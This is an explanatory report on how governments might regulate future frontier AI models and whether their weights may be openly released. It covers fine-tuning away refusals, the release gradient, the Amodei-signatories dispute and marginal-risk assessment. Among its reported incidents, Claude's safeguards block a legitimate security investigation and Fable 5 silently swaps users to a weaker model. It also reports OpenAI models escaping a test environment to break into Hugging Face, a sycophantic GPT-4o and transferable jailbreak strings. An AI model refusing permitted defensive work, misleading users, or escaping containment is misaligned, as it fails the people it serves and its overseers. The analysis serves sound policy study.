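# Regulating future frontier AI models and deciding whether their weights may be openly released

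## What open release means and how it became a question for governments

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model through an app or a programming interface. Models of both kinds now write software, help with scientific work and find security holes in computer systems. Governments have to decide what to require of more capable future models, and whether developers may publish the weights of those models at all. Publishing the weights gives an expensive technology to people who could never have built it. Some of them will want to do harm with it, and nobody can take it back from them.

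### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and combines them with its weights, through many layers of multiplication and addition, to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights are numbers too, and they start out random. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the prediction, repeating this over trillions of tokens. The final weights contain whatever skill the model has gained. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that training data and the model's design matter too. But someone who has the weights and the code that runs them has a working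 model and doesn't need the training data.

The weights are also just a file, which costs almost nothing to copy. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an essay from the spring of 2026, put the largest open models at around a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, that is a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a leading model, by contrast, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts.

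Fine-tuning means resuming the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights slightly. A hospital might use its own notes, and a speaker of a minority language might use texts in that language. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and NTIA expected the difference to keep growing. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can use it to train the model to stop refusing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

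Distillation copies a model's ability without copying its weights. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model on them. This requires access only to the strong model's outputs, so others can copy some of a closed model's ability through its interface, though how much is disputed. Interconnects argued that distillation helps open models keep pace on benchmarks somewhat, but not necessarily by a lot.

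### From closed to open

A developer can keep a model secret, publish it in full, or choose one of several options in between. Solaiman (2023) distinguished six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The table below follows a similar scale from the *International AI Safety Report*, with some additions.

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer keeps | Example |
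|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Everything | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through an app or website | Weights, usage records, filters, the off switch | Midjourney v7 |
| Interface (API) access | Send requests from their own software | The same | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Interface access with fine-tuning | Also train a custom version on the developer's servers | The same | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
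| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Training data, usually training code | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 (Meta) |
| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Also study and repeat the training | A legal claim against forbidden uses | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Full open source | All of this, for any purpose | Nothing | GPT-Neo (EleutherAI) |

Access for vetted users does not have its own row because a developer can limit almost any form of access in the table, whether an app, an interface or even a download, to people it has checked. Vetting works tolerably well for an app or an interface, since the developer can revoke an account, but it is weak for a download because a single recipient can pass the file on. Developers can also open up access in stages, though that can go wrong too. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before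 publishing the weights, and Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked after 12 days.

Journalists and companies often say "open source" when they mean open weights. Strictly, open source also requires the training code and data and a licence that lets users do what they like, and most published models fall short of that. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with licence restrictions and without training code. The distinction matters to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model, but less to a government worried about misuse, because the weights are enough to misuse a model and licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Llama models although Meta's terms forbade it.

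### Why open weights pose a separate question

Four properties set open weights apart from closed models, and the first is that release cannot be undone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year and which people now download more than three million times a month. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish open models, can delete its copy, which stops many casual users but not anyone who already has the model. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing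 system designed so that no single party controls it. A developer can also publish a better version of an open model, but cannot make people switch to it.

Anyone can also modify the model. Developers protect closed models partly with training and partly with separate filters that screen requests and answers. A person running downloaded weights can leave the filters out. Removing trained-in refusals takes some work, but others have usually done it already. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", slang for a model without its refusals, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Users can often get past a closed model's refusals too, with a cleverly worded request (a jailbreak), but its developer can at least notice this and patch it. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open models are among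 the best known, treats publishing weights and running a service as separate channels in its risk policy of December 2026. The policy requires any model DeepSeek means to publish to be tested without the service's filters, as Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

Open release also makes a model's use harder to monitor. Anthropic was able to ban and report accounts that had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" because every request passed through its servers. Nobody sees every request to an open model. This makes it harder for both supporters and opponents of open release to make their case, because neither useful work nor abuse on private machines is counted.

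Finally, an open model runs without its developer, so it keeps working if the company raises its prices, goes bankrupt or receives an order from its government to stop. Hardware limits this independence. Interconnects estimated that serving a model of eight trillion weights would take on the order of 100 high-end Nvidia chips, at about $10,000 a day, but stressed that this was a rough guess. A company, a state or a well-funded criminal group could manage that, but an individual with a laptop could not. Smaller models need much less. NTIA observed that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so a government may keep some leverage through the firms that rent out the machines. It has very little leverage over the developer once the weights are released. A regulator can watch what happens with a closed model and then order a change, but it has to do most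 of what it can about an open model before release.

### What people use open models for

People mostly use open models for the same things as closed models, but more cheaply and with more control. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarised a congressional report of November 2026 on American companies that use Chinese open models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Airbnb cited the "full flexibility" of open models. US models could cost up to 30 times more per token through an interface. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, 60 percent of American token requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes people who run models on private machines. Hospitals and banks can keep sensitive data in-house, and vehicles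 and drones can run a model on board when even a few tens of milliseconds of delay would be too long. Safety researchers take open models apart to see how they work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes another use. When OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first tried Claude models for the investigation, but their safeguards blocked much of the analysis, so it used a version of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Criminals exploit the same advantages. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that the security firm CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

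### Why the rules concern models that do not exist yet

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. In 2019, OpenAI thought GPT-2, which had about 1.5 billion weights, too risky to publish in full, but it is now far less capable than frontier models. A law takes a year or more to write and pass, and developers release several generations of models in that time, so a law about the most capable models will have to cover models its drafters have never seen.

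This is more pressing for open weights because their release cannot be undone. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arise only after someone had built or released a model with the dangerous capability. If that model is open, the evidence comes too late for it. Regulators do get some warning, because new capabilities have tended to appear in closed models first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement by AI scientists from several countries, puts open models only several months behind. The capabilities of today's closed models are therefore a fair forecast of what anyone may be able to download next year, if nothing intervenes.

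Past forecasts of harm have a poor record, though. Interconnects notes that people called open weights extremely dangerous at the time of GPT-2 and again when GPT-4 came out in 2023, and both alarms passed. A ban based on the fears of 2019 would have outlawed models that turned out to pose little danger. Özcan and colleagues counter this kind of argument by saying that the absence of a catastrophe so far is no evidence of safety, since capabilities keep growing. Both points seem right, so regulators need some way to tell a false alarm from a real one before a model is released.

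### How the question reached governments

The first serious attempt to hold back weights came from a company, OpenAI. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released a version with 124 million weights immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By August, OpenAI reported, it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, which suggests that one developer's caution can achieve little alone. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online.

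In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments and published its report in July 2024. It advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for now, because the evidence did not settle whether restrictions were warranted. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

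That same month DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's closed o1 on several benchmarks, and open release became a question of rivalry between countries as well as safety. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models and called on the government to encourage them. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

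In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and gave access only to selected organisations for defensive security work. People immediately asked what would happen when an open model had similar abilities. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed that summer. Moonshot rated Kimi K3 behind the best closed models overall but level with them in some categories. In July more than 70 companies signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. In August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, after security reviews and after warning organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems.

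The Chinese government has not settled the question either. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) pointed out that Xi Jinping, in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai that many observers read as endorsing open release, also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. By late November, Alibaba had unveiled the newest model in its flagship Qwen series, one of the most downloaded open model families in the world, without releasing the weights.

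## What is claimed for and against restricting open release

In July 2026 some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter against restricting open weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) pointed out that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google, which do sell such access, joined within days. The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270 signatories, but Anthropic is not one of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He asked for compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

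Amodei and the signatories agree on more than the headlines suggested.

| Question | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should governments ban open weights as a category? | No | No |
| Do open weights widen access to AI? | Yes | Yes |
| Do they strengthen competition? | Yes | Yes, "at least for some use cases" |
| Do they give customers more control? | Yes | Yes |
| Can a developer take back released weights? | No | No |
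| How should governments deal with wrongful distillation? | Targeted legal and commercial measures | The same |
| Do open weights make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes, because many people can examine the model | Not necessarily; the opposite is at least as likely |
| Does broad access help defenders more than attackers? | Defenders need tools comparable to the attackers' | Not necessarily, and perhaps least of all in biology |
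| Should testing before release be compulsory? | No stated position; protections should follow "real and demonstrated harms" | Yes, for all sufficiently capable models |

Amodei disputes two of the claims, those about safeguards and defenders, by objecting that neither "necessarily" holds. But the signatories did not claim that either necessarily holds. They wrote that AI safety "may depend on" letting more people test models, and they never wrote that defenders would have the advantage over attackers. They also discussed only cyberattacks, whereas his counterexample is biology, so each side could be right about its own subject.

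Compulsory testing matters more for legislation than either dispute. Real-world harm would appear only after release, which is too late for an open model. A laboratory test could reveal a danger earlier, and the signatories' position allows for this, since they also endorse rigorous evaluation. Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. If failing means the developer may not publish the weights, he opposes a general ban on open models but would accept bans on particular ones.

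### Price, competition and control of data

The signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public agencies can adapt open models but cannot afford to train their own, so a ban would leave them to rent a model or go without. The Little Tech Association, which wrote to the White House on 22 July on behalf of 179 start-ups (by the count in AI Central's *Cui Bono*), argues the same. The strength of the argument depends on how broad the restriction is. A rule covering only the most capable models would leave smaller ones unrestricted, and the signatories themselves advise organisations to keep frontier-scale models for "genuine frontier problems". AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counters that open models that trail the frontier won't be good enough if useful applications come to need frontier models.

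The competition argument for open release is that if a few companies own every good model, they can dictate prices and terms, while an open model lets any cloud company offer the same service. Business customers were already complaining about prices. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said in July that pricing by the token had "gone completely wrong". But somebody still has to pay for training, and AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps only firms with other lucrative businesses will give frontier models away, and perhaps only for a time.

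*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the argument to countries. It argues that foreign developers will keep publishing strong models and users will take what is available, so American restrictions will drive users to Chinese models without containing the capability. In June 2026, US export controls took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline worldwide for 18 days, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown began. The premise that foreign developers will keep publishing strong models has weakened since then. DeepSeek may now withhold a model's weights when it cannot demonstrate a margin of safety against grave risks, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), and China's draft export ban could hold back others. R Street anticipated this possibility and argued that if China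 closes its models, American open models become more valuable, because they may be the only ones that neither government controls.

Control of data is the least disputed benefit of open release. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the examples of classified material, legally privileged material, and work that needs an audit trail for a court or regulator. A customer that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to trust a provider's promise of confidentiality, as it would with a closed model. But only the customer needs the weights for this, so they don't have to be public. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) suggests gated downloads, in which a developer gives the weights only to people it has checked, but acknowledges that such weights can leak, as those of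 Meta's first LLaMA models did.

### Outside scrutiny

The signatories argue that publishing a model's weights should make it safer, as publishing source code does for software. They say that when anyone can examine a program, more people find its flaws and its developers can fix them, while a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. R Street gives the example of Linux, the open operating system that runs more than 96 percent of the world's top one million servers.

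In 2023, Seger and colleagues made an early case that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, although they thought openness had done more good than harm until then. They doubt the comparison with software. A software patch usually removes a flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates, but researchers may not be able to tell what inside a model causes bad behaviour, and their fixes tend to be partial. A software patch also protects its user, while a safety patch for a model often stops the user from doing something, so some users have a reason to refuse it.

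Studying open models can also reveal weaknesses in closed ones. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to calculate strings of characters that made the models obey forbidden requests. The same method then worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. An attacker could have done this too, which supports caution, but the open weights also let researchers find a weakness that the closed models shared, which is the kind of discovery the signatories have in mind.

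Outsiders need deep access to a model, including the ability to fine-tune it, to find complicated safety problems. Seger and colleagues would provide this access through special research interfaces and independent auditors. They warn that a developer who can pick its own auditor may pick a friendly one, so this alternative depends on good rules. Amodei's doubt about safeguards is most convincing here, because even with full access, finding a flaw is easier than building a safeguard that still works when someone who has the model tries to remove it.

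### Irreversible release and lost monitoring

Supporters of restriction argue that some future model will be able to help people cause severe harm, that nobody can be certain of detecting this ability before release, and that a developer cannot take the weights back afterward. They conclude that developers should test capable models first and withhold the weights if the results are bad. Amodei holds a version of this view, as do Seger and colleagues. *The problem with DeepSeek*, a December 2025 article in the newsletter Transformer, cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn but still circulates widely.

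Hardly anyone disputes that releasing weights is irreversible. The signatories themselves say that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The disagreement is about whether dangerous models are close, and some developers of open models now think they are. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November 2026 that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach a threshold where they could do harm. Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent and Moonshot had both reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models before release.

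An August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers replies that a restriction needs evidence that meets some minimum level of confidence, and that the model is only one place to stop an attack. Banks can block payments, security firms can fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. The essay called the advantage that the best models gave bad actors "negligible". Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eight months later, and that assessment is now out of date for hacking, though the point about other barriers still holds.

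The essay also accepts that governments could, if necessary, require an outside evaluation before release. Developers would share the results with a government testing body, either the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Although the essay is sceptical of precaution, this position is quite close to Amodei's. The remaining disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof when the tests are inconclusive. AI Frontiers would let the developer publish by default, while DeepSeek's policy allows DeepSeek to withhold the weights until it can show a margin of safety.

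A separate argument for restricting open release is that developers cannot monitor how open models are used, so some attacks will go ahead that the developer of a closed model would have noticed and stopped. Critics answer that developers of closed models cannot be relied on to prevent harm. Mishcon de Reya notes that OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem when its models broke into Hugging Face. That was a serious failure to contain a test, but it is weak evidence of how well companies monitor their customers.

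Mishcon de Reya objects, more convincingly, that withholding weights does little to stop anyone who can train or steal a model. The firm accepts that it hinders less capable attackers, so the benefit is real but limited. US officials were considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese models, and Amodei argues similarly that this would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American companies.

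### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The offence-defence balance is the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". Publishing a capable model helps both attackers and defenders, so the balance determines whether the world becomes safer or more dangerous. Seger and colleagues use five questions from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to judge which side gains more from publication. The table gives their answers for software flaws and applies the same questions to Amodei's example of an engineered pathogen.

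| Question | A flaw in software | An engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Probably, since flaws are easy to find | Less often, since the work takes rare expertise |
| Can they put it to use? | Yes, with a computer and some skill | Only with materials, equipment and laboratory skill |
| How many more people will work on a defence? | Potentially many programmers | A limited number of specialists |
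| Does an effective remedy exist? | Usually a complete patch | Perhaps a vaccine or drug, after development and trials |
| How hard is it to spread the remedy? | Easy, through automatic updates | Hard, since people need physical doses |

The answers mostly favour defenders for software, but the last three favour attackers for pathogens, which is Amodei's point. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid vaccines. A defender with the same model could design a vaccine sooner but would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. But the attacker needs laboratory skill, so Amodei's argument depends on how far a model can make up for a lack of it. He presents this as a worry to be settled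 by testing.

Cyber defence is harder than the table suggests, because a model that finds flaws can find them in all software at once. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) mentions that the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, probably found with AI tools. Someone has to fix each one, and users then have to install the fixes, which they often fail to do. Defenders benefit from having the same model only if they can patch flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, concludes that governments should spend on patching and infrastructure instead of restricting access. Governments can do both, since a delay gives defenders time to make repairs. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

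A delay is worth less if attackers can get the capability elsewhere. R Street reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, ran several older open models in parallel and got results comparable to those from Mythos on the same code. Searching code that is known to contain serious flaws is easier than searching unfamiliar code, so the comparison probably overstates how close the older models are. If freely available models can already find such flaws, withholding one more achieves little, but it also means the earlier releases have helped attackers as well as defenders.

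The signatories claim that defenders need equal tools, and Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in is a very good example. The closed models the company tried could not distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's. Uren recounts that the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. OpenAI had reduced the attacking models' refusals for its test, so the attacker had fewer restrictions than the defender.

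This shows that defenders need a capable model that will not refuse them, but not that everyone else does. Under trusted access, a developer could give vetted security teams a model with fewer refusals. Mishcon de Reya prefers this kind of tiered access to either unrestricted local models or fully closed ones. Such access helps only organisations vetted before an attack.

### Concentration of power

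If advanced AI becomes essential and only a few companies can build it, keeping the weights closed lets those companies, and any government that can give them orders, decide who may use it and for what. The signatories warn of "single points of failure", and AI Frontiers of "digital feudalism", in which workers and public agencies have to rent their tools. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that top-down control could let a government interfere with access to information. Even Elizabeth Seger, who led the cautious 2023 paper, now calls preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

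Events in June 2026 gave this worry some substance. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. When a request looked like distillation, the service switched to a weaker model without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible only after researchers protested. On 12 June Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak. The government then barred all foreign nationals from the two models, and Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing both altogether. The Stimson Center points out that this followed a public clash over military use of Claude, which made some people suspect a political motive. Whatever the motive, customers around the world lost access to the service, whereas they could have kept using a model they had downloaded.

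Open release is only a partial remedy for concentration of power. It spreads models but not the data centres that run the largest ones, and few companies can train a frontier model to give away. Those companies can stop publishing at any time, though users keep the models they already have. Amodei also worries about concentration of power, but his greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether the state publishes its weights, because the most dangerous model may be one it trains in secret.

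Someone can believe that a model could be dangerously misused and still oppose restricting its release, because they think it would be worse for three companies and a government to have sole control of it. A restriction could reduce this drawback if it were temporary, had published criteria, and left the decision to a body that answers to courts and legislators.

### Commercial interests on both sides

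Critics of closed developers say that the developers' warnings protect their own sales. Years ago, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, accused companies that would rather not compete with open source of using fear to win licensing rules, in a remark quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned of a "safety cartel" in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on selling access to closed models, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public when the letter came out. An unnamed source told journalists that leading laboratories or their allies lobby the Trump administration for a ban on open weights every three to five months. This is thin evidence, and Amodei denies that his company does so.

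Companies that support open release have just as much at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains that every additional model creates demand for Nvidia's chips. Google and Amazon design their own chips, but a hospital or regional cloud company that wants to run an open model usually has to buy someone else's. Palantir and Nvidia are building custom open-weight models for US government agencies. AI Central observes that Amodei's proposals also suit Anthropic, because chip controls and action against distillation protect its investment in training. Large companies can also afford compulsory testing more easily than small ones, though Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya thinks this structure is right but that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone.

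A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. A drug company gains when doctors believe that its drug works, and the drug may still work. Regulators ask for trials that other people can check, because the company has a reason to exaggerate and may not notice its own bias. Claims by AI companies should be checked in the same way. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, a rival's open model, posed a major cyberattack risk. An independent laboratory should repeat those tests, and Nvidia's claim that open development "produces stronger defense" should also be tested independently. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, called the timing of the closed laboratories' warnings "very suspicious", but she also thinks that they have genuine safety concerns. People can have both motives at once, and guessing how much each one matters does not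 help a regulator assess the model.

### Which disputed premises can be tested

No experiment can settle how much concentrated power a society should tolerate, or who should bear the burden of proof when results are unclear. Many of the other disputed premises are open to measurement:

- Whether an open model helps attackers. Testers can remove its safeguards, measure what it can do, and compare that with existing tools to find its marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds.
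- Whether a model can make up for a lack of laboratory skill. Researchers can give novices harmless tasks similar to the dangerous ones, with and without the model, and compare the results.
- Whether safeguards last after release. Testers can try to train them away and record the time and cost.
- Whether withholding weights buys useful time. Evaluators can measure how long open models take to match closed ones on the dangerous ability itself.
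- Whether defenders benefit from equal access. Security agencies can compare the time it takes organisations to install a patch with the time it takes attackers to exploit the flaw.
- Whether openness improves scrutiny. Researchers can count the serious flaws that outsiders find in open and closed models, and check how many the developers then fix.
- Whether trusted access can replace open weights for defenders. Governments can run exercises to find out how quickly a small organisation under attack gets a model that will help it.

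## How much evidence a restriction needs, and how to measure added risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is how much more dangerous the world becomes once anyone can download them. A laboratory test can show that the model gives correct instructions for something dangerous, but it can't show the marginal risk, since a textbook, a search engine or an older model may give the same instructions. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of its 2024 report, records that public commenters, from Meta to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, generally accepted marginal risk as the right thing to measure. This left open what to compare a model with, and what a government should do while the measurements are still poor.

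### Six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known method for assessing added risk. Most of its 25 authors worked at universities, though a few worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The paper adapts threat modelling from computer security, in which an analyst works out who might attack a system, how, and what defences already exist. The table gives the method's six steps and the paper's answers for two kinds of misuse as of early 2024.

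| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and who would carry it out | Lone hackers, small groups or states search code for holes | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk, without open models | Attackers have long used automated search tools, and one hole is enough for them | People used Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
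| 3. Describe the existing defences | Firms layer their security, search their own code and pay outsiders who report flaws | Online platforms take images down, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | The authors knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model | Users fine-tune models to depict a particular person, non-experts then use them, and there are real victims |
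| 5. Judge how easily defences can adapt | Defenders can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems | Stopping the models is hardly feasible, since many run on a laptop; acting against specially tailored versions is |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will invest, and better models will not shift the balance dramatically | Models already released will stay in use, whatever safeguards later ones have |
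| Added risk | Low | Considerable |

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. Four gave no evidence of added risk. One of these four, the discussion of cyberattacks by Seger and colleagues, also left out the existing risk. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it doesn't establish that open models increase the risk of misuse.

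The sixth step matters because the low rating for software flaws depended on the assumption that better models would not change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding flaws. A policymaker who remembered the rating but forgot the assumption would have been relying on an outdated analysis.

The paper also lists the limits of its method. The method provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release or the downsides of not releasing. It covers only risks that people have already thought of. It can show that a model developer and a social media platform need to act together, but it can't make them do so.

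### How NTIA used the idea

NTIA wanted to know whether to restrict the weights of future large models, so it used a narrower definition. A risk counted as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater with large general-purpose models than with smaller models or other technology, such as search engines.
- Future open models would add to it, beyond what those already released have done.

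Sexual images of real people fail the second condition, although open models plainly contribute to the harm. NTIA's definition of a large model started at 10 billion weights, and the models that make these images have far fewer, so a rule for large models would not cover them. NTIA's test identifies the risks that a restriction on large models could reduce, and a risk that fails it may still need some other remedy.

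NTIA recommended monitoring the risks and preparing to act, rather than restricting weights or simply promoting openness. It opposed restrictions for now because the evidence was inconclusive, a ban would prevent some of the research needed to settle the question, and a ban would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights.

Under NTIA's monitoring plan, the government would keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, it would choose early indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. One indicator would be the abilities of closed models. If an indicator crossed its threshold, the government would consider acting. It would restrict access only if the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits, and only after considering whether a measure elsewhere, such as a control on dangerous materials, would work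 better. The restrictions NTIA considered ranged from keeping certain weights off hosting platforms to keeping a model from the public altogether.

NTIA left the choice of thresholds to the government and acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks. Without a threshold, officials can always ask for another study, and open release continues by default while they wait.

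### Added to what?

Whether a model appears to add risk can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical questions about laboratory biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

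Compared with the open models people could already download, gpt-oss-120b added very little. A comparison with the closed model is harder. The scores were close, but the closed model comes with refusals, filters and account bans, so the added risk depends on how well those work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they do. Compared with a world without AI, the answer changes again, because something close to an expert's advice on these questions had become a free download. (Whether a novice could do anything with such advice is a separate problem, which needs laboratory studies.)

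OpenAI published gpt-oss because it concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this comparison ties the decision to "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

Each baseline suits a different decision. A regulator deciding whether to block one release needs to compare it with existing open models, because blocking it would leave those in place. A developer choosing between selling access and publishing weights should compare those two forms of release. The comparison with no AI matters to whoever decides how much a country should spend on defence. Somebody has to make that comparison regularly to track how far the total risk has risen.

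Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, uses another reference point, the best closed models. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, an open model that surpasses them gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one at the same level gets standard tests, and one well below gets a lighter check. This saves effort, but the best closed models keep improving. An open model with the hacking skills Mythos had in April 2026 would face demanding tests if it appeared while those skills were still at the frontier, but a light check once closed models had moved well ahead, even though it would find the same holes in the same unpatched software.

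The framework partly guards against this. It sets red lines, meaning outcomes that are unacceptable whatever other models can do, and it places the danger threshold lower for open models than for closed ones because users can remove an open model's safeguards. The threshold also depends on how much harm a society can absorb at the time. It seems reasonable to use distance from the frontier to decide which models to test first, but not to judge whether a model is safe.

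### How small steps add up

Suppose ten open models are released in turn, and each raises the expected yearly harm by 5 percent over the one before. A regulator who blocks any release that adds more than 10 percent will approve all ten. Together they raise the harm by 63 percent, since 1.05 to the tenth power is about 1.63. After twenty releases the increase is 165 percent. If the regulator had measured every release against the level of harm before the first one, the second would have exceeded the limit, at 10.25 percent.

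Through baseline drift, releases that each look acceptable can add up to a substantial risk, as Tse and colleagues accept, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Drift also rewards carelessness. The first developer to release a model with a dangerous ability without testing for it lowers the marginal risk of everyone else's release, so the next developer can truthfully report that its model adds almost no risk. NTIA wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

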